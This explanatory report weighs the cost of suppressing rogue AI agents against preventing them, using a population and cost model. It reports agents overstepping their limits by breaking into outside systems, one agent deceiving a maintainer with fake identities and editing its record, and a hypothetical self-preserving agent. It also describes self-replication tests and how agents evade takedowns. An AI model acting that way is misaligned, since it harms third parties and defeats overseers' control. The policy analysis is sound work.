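# The Cost of Suppressing Rogue AI Agents Compared with Preventing Them

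## What rogue agents are and how they are dealt with

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a command line or an email account, so it can take many steps without a person directing each one. Companies use agents to write software and answer customers, and criminals use them to attack computer networks. In 2026, agents built by the leading AI companies broke into outside systems that nobody had told them to enter. A rogue agent is an agent acting harmfully outside the control of anyone entitled to stop it. This includes agents launched by criminals and agents that went beyond the limits their owners set.

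Governments and companies can spend money on preventing rogue agents, for instance by testing models before release. Or they can wait until rogue agents appear, then find them, shut them down, repair the damage, and pay for all of it again when more appear. Most policies combine the two, and the best balance depends a good deal on what an agent needs to keep running.

### The parts of an agent

An agent consists of a model and a scaffold. The model is a trained network that produces the agent's next action based on its situation. The scaffold is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. It passes the model a description of the task, carries out each action the model proposes, and returns the result so that the model can propose the next one. To act in the outside world, the agent also needs accounts, computing power and often money. Somebody supplies each of these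 parts and can often take it away.

The model is the most obvious place to intervene. When it runs on its developer's own servers, the developer can refuse requests from a customer who misuses it. The developer cannot do this with an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters and run it privately. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) attributes the falling cost of AI-assisted attacks largely to hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). These resellers illegally pass on access to a hosted model's API, the interface through which programs send it requests. Attackers who go through a reseller are presumably harder for the developer to identify and cut off.

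Scaffolds are harder to withdraw because they are ordinary software that can be copied for free. The frameworks in the NCSC's warning began as tools for red teaming, in which an organisation hires people to attack its own systems to find weak points. The scaffold is still a good place for a company to intervene with its own agents, because the company sets permissions and keeps logs there.

Outsiders can do more about an agent's accounts. An email service, a code-hosting site or a bank can suspend a customer or refuse to open the account. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, judged that models could not reliably complete key steps of self-replication, meaning setting up a working copy on another machine or account. Its example was the identity check required to rent cloud computing. That judgement is now dated, because within months an agent under test had invented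 several human identities and used them on a real software project. However, fooling volunteers on the internet is probably easier than passing a cloud company's passport check.

A model must also run on processors, and a compute provider (a company that rents out processors or servers) can turn them off. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases an emergency response plan on this physical dependence. It lists what an advanced system needs to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. Factories and robots matter only for a system that could keep running without human help. For the agents of 2026, data centres and networks are the practical targets.

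Freezing the payment card an agent uses for servers and accounts can stop it as surely as shutting down its server. Cryptocurrency makes this less effective because users can open accounts and move funds without registration or identification, and payments are irreversible (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026). Their survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, lists "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining cryptocurrency and AI. An agent running on hijacked computers may need no money.

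Removing one part will often halt an agent, but keeping it halted is harder because some parts, especially accounts, are easy to replace.

### Three origins

Criminals deploy some rogue agents on purpose, and the evidence for this is plentiful by late 2026. The FBI has warned that hackers are using agents to automate attacks on government, law enforcement and critical infrastructure (The Hacker News, *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government*, 2026). Switzerland has confirmed its first five attacks with AI agents, of which four succeeded, two of them against operators of critical infrastructure (The Hacker News, *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators*, 2026). Five cases are too few for a success rate, and failed attacks are less likely to be noticed. The NCSC's account is more useful for thinking about cost. It has seen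 a marked rise in such attacks since September, but it also says that they exploit no new weaknesses and that the tools give a typical attacker no new capability. The tools have changed the speed, scale, persistence and price of attacks, so defenders face more of a problem they already know how to treat.

Other rogue agents start with a legitimate task and exceed it, or leave the test environment their developer put them in. This has also happened repeatedly. In the best-known case, in July 2026, OpenAI models that were supposed to be solving a hacking challenge broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Axios reported in *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). By October, Mapping Ignorance's *The ‘WarGames’ problem* (2026) also listed intrusions by OpenAI's agents into government sites, by Anthropic's Claude into four companies' systems, and by Google's Gemini into three companies'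 systems.

Two further cases went beyond a technical break-in. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) describes an agent that tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The agent researched the project's volunteer maintainers, created fake identities, and used them to talk a real maintainer into approving the change. When somebody challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The agent's use of Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, first alerted the institute. In the other case, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki as a message board for collaborating on their tasks. They imitated one of its administrators by registering a nearly identical name containing a Cyrillic letter.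 OpenAI appears to have known about this months before the public did.

A third kind of rogue agent would keep itself running and make copies of itself. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this rogue replication and describes a self-sustaining population of agents that continues without authorisation after its original task ends, and that no party can shut down across all the systems it occupies. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of how such a population could start. An agent inside an AI laboratory begins working to preserve itself, and by the time researchers notice the odd resource use and try to isolate it, several copies are already running elsewhere. Researchers have produced self-replication in tests, but no public record shows a self-sustaining population in the wild.

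It is unclear how reassuring this is. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative" because the only two studies it reviewed on the subject pointed in opposite directions. The review covers systems only up to mid-2025, however, which makes it old for this field. It also notes that realistic evidence on the most dangerous properties may be unobtainable, since no responsible researcher would release a replicating agent to see how it fares. And if an incident like the one on the German wiki can go undisclosed for months, the absence of a public case is fairly weak evidence that none has occurred.

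The origins can also overlap. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes agents that people deliberately send out to replicate from agents that replicate on their own initiative, and warns that even attackers with few resources may soon be able to release the first kind. The difference matters little to whoever has to remove the copies, because in both cases there is "no single off switch".

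### Breaking in, breaking out, escape and infiltration

In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026), Oliver Sourbut sorts events into four types by the boundary the agent crosses, regardless of who or what started them. The first is breaking in, or unauthorised access to somebody else's system, and the second is breaking out of the environment meant to contain the agent. He counts both as having happened and uses the Hugging Face attack as his running example. In October 2026, he judged the other two, full escape and insider infiltration, to be still hypothetical, "but perhaps nearby".

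The types call for different responses. A criminal's agent can break into systems without first escaping, because nobody was containing it. An agent that breaks out of a test may still depend on its developer's servers, in which case the developer can end the episode by stopping the run. The developer can't do this after a full escape, when the model is running on machines the developer does not control. In an infiltration, the agent works inside an organisation using access that the organisation itself granted, so there is no foreign server for outsiders to seize. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has studied whether agents could already start such "rogue deployments" inside AI companies, and 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses that study.

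Sourbut writes that cybercrime already does trillions of dollars of damage a year worldwide but is largely manageable, because defenders keep finding and patching weaknesses about as fast as attackers find them. This is a serious argument for accepting the recurring cost of suppressing rogue agents. But it rests on experience with human attackers and conventional malware, and it applies much better to criminals' agents than to agents that have fully escaped.

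### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Several writers object to calling any of these agents rogue. Deven Desai, a professor of business law and ethics at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues in Mapping Ignorance that only humans go rogue. He says software that pursues a fixed objective will try every option its makers have not ruled out, which computer scientists have understood for decades. He names the problem after *WarGames*, the 1983 film in which an AI playing a game nearly sets off a nuclear war. He worries that the word obscures the companies' responsibility by suggesting that the agents were beyond their control and that they could have done little about it. Techdirt also calls the term an unhelpful anthropomorphism. In August, Fortune (2026) quoted a commentator who said Anthropic's agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do".

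People had told the agents to complete a task, but not to attack strangers on the way. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), stresses that no one had specifically authorised the actions in three of the summer's incidents. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has explained that a system given a goal has to work out how to reach it, which amounts to forming subgoals that nobody chose. Training can widen the gap between what people ask for and what agents do. 80,000 Hours explains that developers reward models for solving problems aggressively, and METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks.

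One can also defend the word "rogue" without taking a view on machine minds. David Krueger, an AI researcher, recalls in Fortune (2026) that Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a philosopher in 2023 that it could hack and ruin him. Few people worried, since a chatbot could only reply, but an agent can do whatever a person could do at a computer.

Desai's point about responsibility still holds, and it matters for comparing costs. If a company could have kept an agent in bounds by specifying limits or properly sealing a test environment, then the incident was preventable, perhaps at low cost, and the company's choices imposed the cost of the clean-up on others. From here on, "rogue" means that an agent is doing harm and nobody entitled to stop it has it under control. Calling an agent rogue implies nothing about its motives and does not excuse anyone.

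### Prevention, suppression and containment

Prevention is spending that stops rogue agents from appearing. Suppression is continuing spending to find them, remove them and repair the damage. It typically works through takedowns, which remove an agent or a network of agents by closing its accounts, servers, domains or payment channels. Suppression aims for containment, in which the number of rogue agents and the harm they do stay below a stated level. For example, a bank practises containment when it tolerates a certain amount of card fraud and spends enough to keep fraud at that level.

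Other writers use "containment" differently. Newspapers say an agent "broke out of containment" when it leaves a test environment, but building a better test environment counts as prevention. Gruetzemacher uses the word for the emergency step of halting an incident by cutting off the infrastructure an AI system depends on. In a separate step, neutralisation, responders eliminate the threat before anyone restores the infrastructure. He argues that without neutralisation, conditions return to what they were, and a hostile system might have left dormant copies on scattered devices. His distinction is also useful for estimating costs, because a takedown that halts an agent without eliminating it only delays it.

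The common measures fall roughly along a line from before training to after harm.

| Stage | Typical measure | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | Prevention |
| During training | Safety training; secure environments for practice tasks | Prevention |
| Before release | Tests for hacking and self-replication; limits on who gets the model | Prevention |
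| When a customer signs up | Identity checks by developers, compute providers and payment firms | Both |
| During use | Monitoring of accounts and network traffic | Both |
| After detection | Takedowns | Suppression |
| After harm | Repairing systems and compensating victims | Suppression |

The measures in the middle rows are hard to classify as either prevention or suppression. An identity check can stop a criminal from renting a server for an agent. After a takedown, the same check makes it harder for that criminal to return under a new name and gives investigators a record to follow. Counting its whole cost as prevention makes prevention look too expensive and suppression too cheap, while counting it all as suppression does the reverse. Software patching is also hard to classify. It reduces the damage an agent can do without changing how many agents there are, but its cost resembles a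 recurring one because new flaws keep appearing.

Some suppression costs will arise whatever developers do, because capable open-weight models are already in circulation and testing future models before release will not recall them. For the rest, the choice between suppression and prevention depends on whether society can bear the recurring cost of suppression and under what conditions prevention would be cheaper.

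## Comparing a recurring cost with an upfront one

Suppression is a recurring cost, while much of the cost of prevention comes upfront. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, describes damaging AI incidents as a stream of costs that erodes the benefits of AI over time. Comparing such a stream with an upfront cost requires knowing how many rogue agents will be at large, what each costs, and how much a future cost matters today.

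The illustrative model below can show which quantities matter most and where a small change in one of them has a large effect. Its round numbers are invented, so it can't be used to estimate what suppression costs in 2026.

### How many agents there will be

Let N be the number of rogue agents at large. The inflow m is the number of new ones per week that are not copies of existing ones. Each existing agent also makes an average of b working copies per week, and defenders remove a share s of the live agents per week. The copying rate b depends mostly on how easily agents get hold of servers and accounts, and the removal rate s on how fast defenders can find agents and cut off what they run on. In a week, N changes by

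m + bN − sN

If s is greater than b, the population settles at the level where removals balance arrivals and copies. Setting the expression to zero gives N = m/(s − b). With 100 arrivals a week, a copying rate of 0.1 and a removal rate of 0.5, that is 100/0.4, or 250 agents. Removals happen continuously through the week, so at a rate of 0.5 an agent survives for two weeks on average, and about 39% of the agents alive on one Monday are gone by the next.

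If s is less than or equal to b, the population never levels off. With b at 0.1 and s at 0.05, it would eventually double about every 14 weeks, and stopping all new arrivals would not end the growth.

The gap between the removal rate, s, and the copying rate matters more than either rate alone. If s falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1. Defenders still remove agents twice as fast as the agents copy themselves, but the population rises from 250 to 1,000. The population also takes longer to return to its normal level after a sudden surge, with the excess halving every seven weeks instead of every 1.7 weeks.

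### What they cost

Suppose that each agent does $2,000 of harm per week, each removal costs $1,000, and detection costs $200,000 a week however many agents there are. The weekly cost is then

2,000 × N + 1,000 × sN + 200,000

With 250 agents, the cost is $500,000 in harm, $125,000 for removals and $200,000 for detection. The total is $825,000 a week, or $42.9 million a year.

| Case | Agents at large | Removals per week | Cost per week | Cost per year |
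|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 250 | 125 | $825,000 | $42.9 million |
| Inflow halved to 50 | 125 | 62.5 | $512,500 | $26.7 million |
| Removal rate down to 0.2 | 1,000 | 200 | $2.4 million | $124.8 million |
| Copying rate up to 0.4 | 1,000 | 500 | $2.7 million | $140.4 million |

Slower removal does not save money on removals, because each agent has longer to copy itself before defenders reach it. When s drops to 0.2, defenders have to carry out 200 removals a week instead of 125.

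In the starting case, a new agent and all the copies descended from it number 1.25 on average and spend a combined 2.5 weeks at large. They do $5,000 of harm and cost $1,250 to remove, so preventing one arrival saves $6,250. With a removal rate of 0.2, it would save $22,000. Prevention is therefore worth much more where suppression is weak.

### What a stream of costs is worth today

Present value is the sum today that is worth as much as a stream of future payments. It depends on the discount rate r, which sets how much less a payment counts for each year it is delayed. At 5%, $105 next year counts the same as $100 now. A cost of C every year forever has a present value of C/r, so at that rate $42.9 million a year is worth $858 million today.

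A measure that permanently halved the number of new rogue agents would save $16.25 million a year. At a 5% discount rate, those savings have a present value of $325 million, so the measure would be worth up to that much upfront. The figure rises to $542 million at a 3% rate and falls to $232 million at 7%.

Whether the measure is permanent matters even more. A measure that halves the inflow is worth about $70 million if it works for five years and about $30 million if it works for two. Developers release new models often, and safety training for one model does not automatically carry over to the next, so much of what looks like an upfront cost may be a recurring one. In that case, it is simpler to skip the present value calculation and compare this year's spending on prevention with the $16.25 million it saves.

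The recurring cost of suppression may not stay constant either. If it starts at C and grows at a rate g each year, its present value at a discount rate r is C/(r − g). At a 5% discount rate, growth of 2% a year raises the present value from $858 million to $1.43 billion, and growth of 4% raises it to $4.29 billion. If the cost instead shrinks by 5% a year because defenders get better tools, the present value falls to $429 million. There is reason to expect growth. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how more people gain an incentive to acquire an AI capability as the cost of reproducing it falls.

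Once g reaches r, the present value is no longer finite. Each future year then costs at least as much in today's money as the year before, so the sum grows without limit. But a cost can't outgrow the whole economy forever. At some point either its growth slows or people stop paying and live with the harm, so the infinite sum doesn't justify paying any price for prevention. Over the first ten years, growth of 5% raises the present value of the bill moderately, from $331 million to $409 million. The sum becomes infinite because of costs in the distant future, which nobody knows much about.

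### When the team cannot keep up

In the model so far, defenders remove the same share of agents however many there are. But real defenders have a limited number of investigators, and hosting companies have limited staff to answer abuse reports. Suppose defenders can remove at most 150 agents per week. They normally remove 125, which seems to leave a comfortable margin.

The team reaches its limit at 300 agents. Above that, the population changes by 100 + 0.1N − 150 per week, so it shrinks if it is below 500 and grows if it is above 500. If a surge takes the population to 400, the team works at full capacity and brings it back to 300 in about seven weeks. If a surge takes it to 600, 160 agents appear each week and the team removes only 150. The excess over 500 then doubles every seven weeks, even though neither the agents nor the team has changed since the quiet period.

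The longer defenders wait, the more capacity they need. At 600 agents, they need a capacity of just over 160 removals a week to make the population shrink. If they wait six months, they face about 1,850 agents and need a capacity of 285 removals a week. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* warns that containment measures may be ineffective if AI systems gain significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. A staffing limit is one way containment could become ineffective, even against agents that are not especially clever.

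The threshold equals the weekly capacity minus the inflow, divided by the copying rate. Each additional removal the team can manage per week raises it by ten agents, and halving the inflow raises it from 500 to 1,000. Prevention thus provides some insurance against surges, whose value is not included in the $325 million. If the copying rate doubled to 0.2, however, there would be no safe level, and the population would climb past the team's capacity even without a surge.

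One therefore can't judge suppression by its performance in a normal week. A team that has contained rogue agents for years at a steady cost might be far from its threshold or close to it, and its budget would look the same either way.

### Disasters that nobody can undo

The model includes only harm that money can repair. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, separates cases that are difficult and perhaps very expensive to contain from cases where the loss of control is permanent. The model can represent the first kind as a higher harm per agent, but the second needs a separate term because defenders could not catch up in any later week.

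The simplest version adds pD to the yearly cost, where p is the chance of such a disaster in a given year and D is the loss. Suppose D is $1 trillion and 250 rogue agents create a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster each year. Then pD is $100 million a year, more than twice the total routine cost. If the chance is proportional to the number of agents, halving the inflow saves $66.25 million a year, which is worth about $1.3 billion upfront, four times as much as without the disaster risk.

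But the chance might not be proportional to the number of agents. It could depend mainly on whether a single, unusually capable agent ever appears. In that case, removing hundreds of ordinary scam agents would hardly reduce the chance, and a good record of takedowns would not be evidence of safety.

Nobody has a reliable figure for p. The Stanford economist Charles Jones has studied what society should spend to reduce risks from AI that could kill everyone. When he ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending came out at slightly more than 8% of GDP (Stanford GSB, 2026). In about a third of the scenarios it was zero, either because the risk was negligible or because spending would have done no good. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) also covers dangers other than rogue agents, such as a person using a model to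 design a lethal virus, so the 8% is not an estimate of what preventing rogue agents is worth. But the spread of his results shows how strongly the answer depends on assumptions that the evidence cannot yet settle.

In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) argues that this uncertainty does not justify leaving the term out. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and he proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The resulting prices would be rough, but probably better than the estimate of zero implied by leaving the term out.

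### How much of the expected loss to spend

The $325 million is the most that halving the inflow could be worth. How much to spend is a separate question, because half the inflow may be too much or too little to prevent. The standard answer in the economics of computer security comes from Gordon and Loeb, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). They consider a firm that wants to protect a set of information. Without further spending, the probability of a breach is v, and a breach would cost the firm L, so its expected loss is vL. If the firm spends z on security, the probability falls to S(z, v), and the net benefit of the spending is

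[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) explains that the firm should keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad classes of the function S, this level of spending never exceeds vL/e, where e is about 2.718, or about 37% of the loss the firm expects.

The source of the 37% is easiest to see in the class where each extra dollar cuts the remaining probability by the same proportion. The probability after spending z is then v × e^(−kz), where k measures how effective the spending is. The firm's total cost is vL × e^(−kz) + z, which is lowest at z = ln(kvL)/k. As a share of the expected loss, this is ln(y)/y, where y = kvL, and it never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%. Spending is highest when security is moderately effective, because the firm needs only a little very effective security and should not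 buy much that barely works. Similarly, Gordon and Loeb found that a firm should not necessarily concentrate on its most vulnerable information, since that may be too expensive to protect.

The same reasoning applies to rogue agents. Of the $858 million in the starting case, $208 million pays for detection, and the other $650 million is proportional to the inflow. Suppose every halving of the inflow costs the same amount upfront, so that going from 100 to 50 arrivals costs as much as going from 50 to 25.

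| Cost of each halving | Best upfront spending | Arrivals per week that remain |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $159 million | 11 |
| $100 million | $217 million | 22 |
| $166 million | $239 million | 37 |
| $300 million | $176 million | 67 |
| $451 million or more | nothing | 100 |

The highest figure in the middle column, $239 million, is 37% of $650 million. If each halving of arrivals costs $300 million, a full halving would still pay for itself, since it saves $325 million. But it would be better to spend $176 million and prevent only a third of arrivals, because spending beyond that costs more than it saves.

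The 37% figure depends on the shape of S, and in particular on returns that diminish in the right way from the first dollar. Some prevention is all or nothing. A test environment with one open connection to the internet may protect no better than one with ten, so most of the benefit comes from closing the last one. If a half-finished measure is useless and a finished one stops all the losses, the finished one is worth paying for as long as it costs less than the entire expected loss. Later theorists have constructed breach functions for which the best investment is close to 100% of the expected loss.

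The original model also treats the attacker's effort as fixed. When the attacker can choose how much effort to invest, the defender's best level of spending can be well above the original model's estimate. This exception matters for rogue agents because the people who run them can see which defences work.

Farrow (2016), in *Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model*, notes that Gordon and Loeb gained their insight by separating a firm's information from the rest of its economic activity, and that L is a loss to the firm. An AI developer whose agent breaks into a stranger's system may bear only a small part of the damage, so it can follow the rule and still spend far too little. If the expected damage is $10 million and the developer expects to pay $1 million of it, the rule would limit its spending to $370,000, while the limit for society as a whole would be $3.7 million.

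### What would have to be true

Both approaches so far need numbers that nobody has. *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters*, an October 2025 RAND report by Brian Jackson and David Frelinger, starts instead with the price of a measure, which people usually know. RAND describes the method as a cost-benefit logic for considering what must be true for the benefits of prevention, mitigation and response to justify their costs. People can then argue about whether those conditions hold. To gauge the stakes, Jackson and Frelinger drew analogies with cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters. Jackson later wrote that the scenarios cost from millions of dollars to billions or more.

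To apply this logic to the model, suppose a government can spend $5 million a year on any one of the three.

- Prevention pays for itself if it stops at least 15 of the 100 weekly arrivals.
- Mitigation, such as patching the systems that agents attack, pays for itself if it reduces the harm per agent by at least 19%, from $2,000 a week to about $1,615.
- Response pays for itself if it raises the removal rate from 0.5 to 0.59, which means finding and removing the average agent after 12 days instead of 14.

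In this example the condition for response looks the easiest to meet, since two days is not much and takedown teams can measure how long agents survive. It is harder to tell whether a prevention programme has stopped 15 agents a week, because agents that never appeared leave no trace. This could bias decisions towards suppression even where prevention is the better investment.

The comparison changes when the possible loss is disastrous. If a permanent loss of control would cost $1 trillion, spending $5 million a year on a measure is justified once it lowers the yearly chance of that loss by 1 in 200,000. Evidence could hardly ever confirm or rule out a reduction that small. The break-even method doesn't remove this uncertainty, but it shows that anyone who rejects the spending has to believe either that the chance is already tiny or that the measure barely reduces it.

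### Why the best policy is usually a mix

Prevention and suppression both have diminishing returns. In the model, raising the removal rate from 0.2 to 0.3 saves $1.05 million a week, before counting the cost of the improvement. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 saves $105,000, and from 0.6 to 0.7 only $70,000. Almost any society with rogue agents should therefore pay for some suppression, but after the first improvements, the next dollar may well do more good in prevention. Each also makes the other somewhat less valuable. If prevention halves the inflow, for example, raising the removal rate from 0.5 to 0.6 saves half as much.

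Prevention also comes too late for agents that run on open-weight models already in circulation. If these make up 60 of the 100 weekly arrivals, stopping all the others would save $260 million of the $650 million that the full inflow costs. More generally, Jackson expects some incidents to happen despite prevention. He cites the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems however good the safety devices are, and he expects AI agents to make such systems even more complex. He therefore recommends resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from incidents, as well as risk management.

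A government that believed it had prevented all rogue agents would still need some detection to know that it was right, so the model's $200,000 a week for detection would be hard to cut.

A mix of prevention and suppression isn't always best. If every halving of the inflow costs more than $451 million, the best policy in the model is suppression alone. A single policy for all rogue agents would also probably be wrong for most of them. No amount of suppression can make up for a disaster that is over before defenders notice it, so agents capable of causing one have to be dealt with almost entirely through prevention, even if suppression remains the cheaper way to deal with ordinary scams.

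### What the model leaves out

The model's most serious omission is adaptation. It treats s as fixed, but operators learn from takedowns. They move to hosts that ignore complaints, spread their agents over more accounts, and copy what the surviving agents did. Unless defenders also improve, the removal rate falls over time, and the annual cost grows instead of staying at $42.9 million. Defenders do learn too, since each agent they catch shows them what to look for.

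The model also treats all agents alike. Suppose 5 of the 100 weekly arrivals are better at hiding, their copies inherit the skill, and defenders remove them at a rate of 0.15 instead of 0.5. These agents make up 5% of arrivals but about 30% of the resulting population of 338. If their removal rate fell to 0.1, their number would grow without limit. The overall figures would still look good for some time, because defenders would keep removing the other 95% of arrivals as quickly as before.

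Harms are just as unequal. An average of $2,000 of damage per agent per week could mean 250 agents that each run small scams, or 249 harmless ones and one that does $500,000 of damage a week. The total is the same, but in the second case defenders should look for the one dangerous agent and could almost ignore the rest, so the number of takedowns would be a very poor measure of their success.

Unlimited growth is unrealistic too, because agents compete for a limited supply of vulnerable computers, gullible victims and cheap servers. If copying slows as the population approaches 10,000 and stops there, a removal rate of 0.05 means the population settles at about 6,500 agents. At $2,000 each, they would still do $13 million of harm a week. A shortage of targets also makes takedowns less valuable, because other agents can exploit the victims that a removed agent leaves behind.

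Finally, the model adds up all costs as if one person paid them. Jackson's paper makes the same simplification and sets aside how benefits and harms fall on different groups. Developers or their customers usually pay for prevention, but the harm may fall on someone else, such as a pensioner who loses savings. Even if prevention lowers the total cost, the people who could pay for it may have little reason to do so.

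## How rogue agents arise and multiply

The inflow of rogue agents and their copying rate have different causes, so a measure that lowers one may not affect the other. The inflow depends on how many people launch harmful agents and how often legitimate agents overstep their limits. The copying rate depends on whether an agent can set up a copy, what the copy costs, and how much the agent can earn or steal to pay for it.

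### Where new agents come from

The inflow from legitimate agents is the number of tasks they carry out multiplied by the chance that a task ends with an agent out of bounds. Anthropic has published one of the few figures relevant to this chance. After finding that Claude had broken into an outside system, the company searched roughly 481 million transcripts from its red team, evaluations, training environments and other sources. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for closer review. The review found four incidents, or about one per 120 million transcripts searched, and nothing else as serious.

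That rate would be a poor basis for a forecast, because all four incidents happened in a tiny part of the work, cybersecurity evaluations built by the same outside partner. Agents doing office tasks may well have a lower rate, and agents practising break-ins with a live internet connection a far higher one. This concentration is fairly good news for prevention, because fixing one badly built test can prevent a large share of new cases.

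The number of rogue agents that criminals launch depends more on price. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a May 2026 experiment, the AI safety group Palisade Research used only publicly available models and ran the open-weight ones on free scaffolds. Developers can train a model to refuse criminal requests, but anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing. A criminal also needs to launch very few agents if they copy themselves.

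### Two ways to make a copy

An agent can copy only its scaffold to a new machine and keep renting a model from a company that hosts one, or it can copy the model as well and run it there.

*Personality self-replicators*, an Alignment Forum essay from March 2026, describes the danger from agents that copy only their scaffolds. Its example is OpenClaw, an open-source framework in which a small set of text files defines an agent. Copying those files is much easier than getting a frontier model out of its developer's data centre. According to the essay, such agents are unlikely to be an existential threat, but they are likely to cause harm in similar ways to computer viruses and to be similarly hard to shut down.

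Copying the model takes more storage and computing power. The largest model that copied itself in Palisade's experiment occupies about 119 gigabytes and needs two H100s, expensive processors used to run AI. The smaller models fit on a single A100, an older processor.

| | Copying the scaffold only | Copying the model too |
|---|---|---|
| What moves | A few text files | The scaffold and up to about 119 gigabytes of model |
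| Main running cost | Fees for each request to the hosted model | $1–2 an hour for one A100, $5–8 for two H100s, or nothing if stolen |
| Choice of model | Any model the agent can get access to | Open-weight or stolen models |
| Who can stop it | The company hosting the model, or whoever controls the machine or accounts | Whoever controls each machine |

An agent that rents its model is vulnerable because one company can cut off many copies at once. This vulnerability is greatest when only a few companies host models good enough to keep a rogue agent going. But agents may not stay with one provider. *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* (Collins, 2026) reports that Irregular, an AI security lab, observed agents switching their underlying model without a human telling them to. An agent that can do this might respond to losing its account by moving to another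 provider, or to an open-weight model that no provider controls. The same agent can therefore use both ways of copying at different times.

### Palisade's experiment

Palisade ran more than 1,000 trials to test whether an agent could break into a server and leave a working copy there without human help. In a typical trial, the researchers gave an agent a single instruction and put a vulnerable machine within its reach. They counted a trial as a success when the model on the second machine answered requests.

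The open-weight models copied themselves. Claude and GPT could not copy themselves because their developers keep the parameters private, so the researchers had them copy the open-weight Qwen3.5-122B. The table covers the first step, in which a model is copied from one machine to another.

| Agent's model | Model copied | Runs | Refusals | Successes | Success rate without refusals | Success rate in all runs |
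|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |

Palisade's headline rates leave out refusals, which makes sense for estimating what a criminal could achieve with an open-weight model stripped of its safety training. The last column is more relevant for a hosted model, because an attacker can't simply remove its refusals. However, Palisade found that refusals were inconsistent and sensitive to how it described the task. The samples are also small. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 runs, so its true success rate could plausibly be from about 22% to 47%.

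Claude Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessors. Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier, took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but produced a working copy in only two. The obstacle was therefore setting up the model on the new machine, which is ordinary technical work. Developers train their models to do this kind of work because customers pay for it, so they can hardly avoid improving this part of self-replication. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are now well behind the best models, which would probably do better.

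Claude left behind a copy of Qwen3.5-122B, not of itself, so the 81% doesn't show that a rogue Claude could multiply at that rate. Qwen3.5-122B then had to make the next copy with its own abilities, and it succeeded in 19% of its first-step runs. When the researchers started further runs from machines that Qwen3.5-122B had already taken over, with a new weakness each time, its success rate was 9% at the second step and 6% at the third. If every copy had only one try, about one attempt in a thousand would get through all three steps, but a real agent could try again.

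In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a server in Canada to machines in the United States, Finland and India in three consecutive steps, taking 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped it. They had given one instruction at the start, and each copy passed it on to the next. This single demonstration shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often one would succeed.

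The conditions were also easy. Each target had one simple weakness and none of the defences that a real company would normally have. The researchers gave the agents the target's location and told them to replicate. Outside the laboratory, an agent would have to find reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable processors, which few servers on the public internet have. Palisade thinks this search is probably the main bottleneck.

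The copying rate of an agent that spreads by hijacking servers depends a good deal on its search, because the rate is the number of suitable servers it finds each week multiplied by its success rate. At a 33% success rate, it would reach a copying rate of 0.1 per week by finding one suitable server about every three weeks. If real defences cut its success rate to 1%, it would need to find ten a week to copy itself at the same rate. A copy took less than an hour in Palisade's chain, so the time needed to make each copy is unlikely to limit the rate.

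### Other tests of self-replication

Earlier tests mostly measured parts of self-replication or gave the agent access to the new machine. RepliBench, released by Black and colleagues in 2025, consists of 86 tasks in 20 families, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). The tasks cover obtaining resources and a model's parameters, setting up the copy and keeping it running. In 15 of the 20 families, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Full self-replication is harder because an agent has to complete all the steps in one go, and a single step it can't do is enough to stop it.

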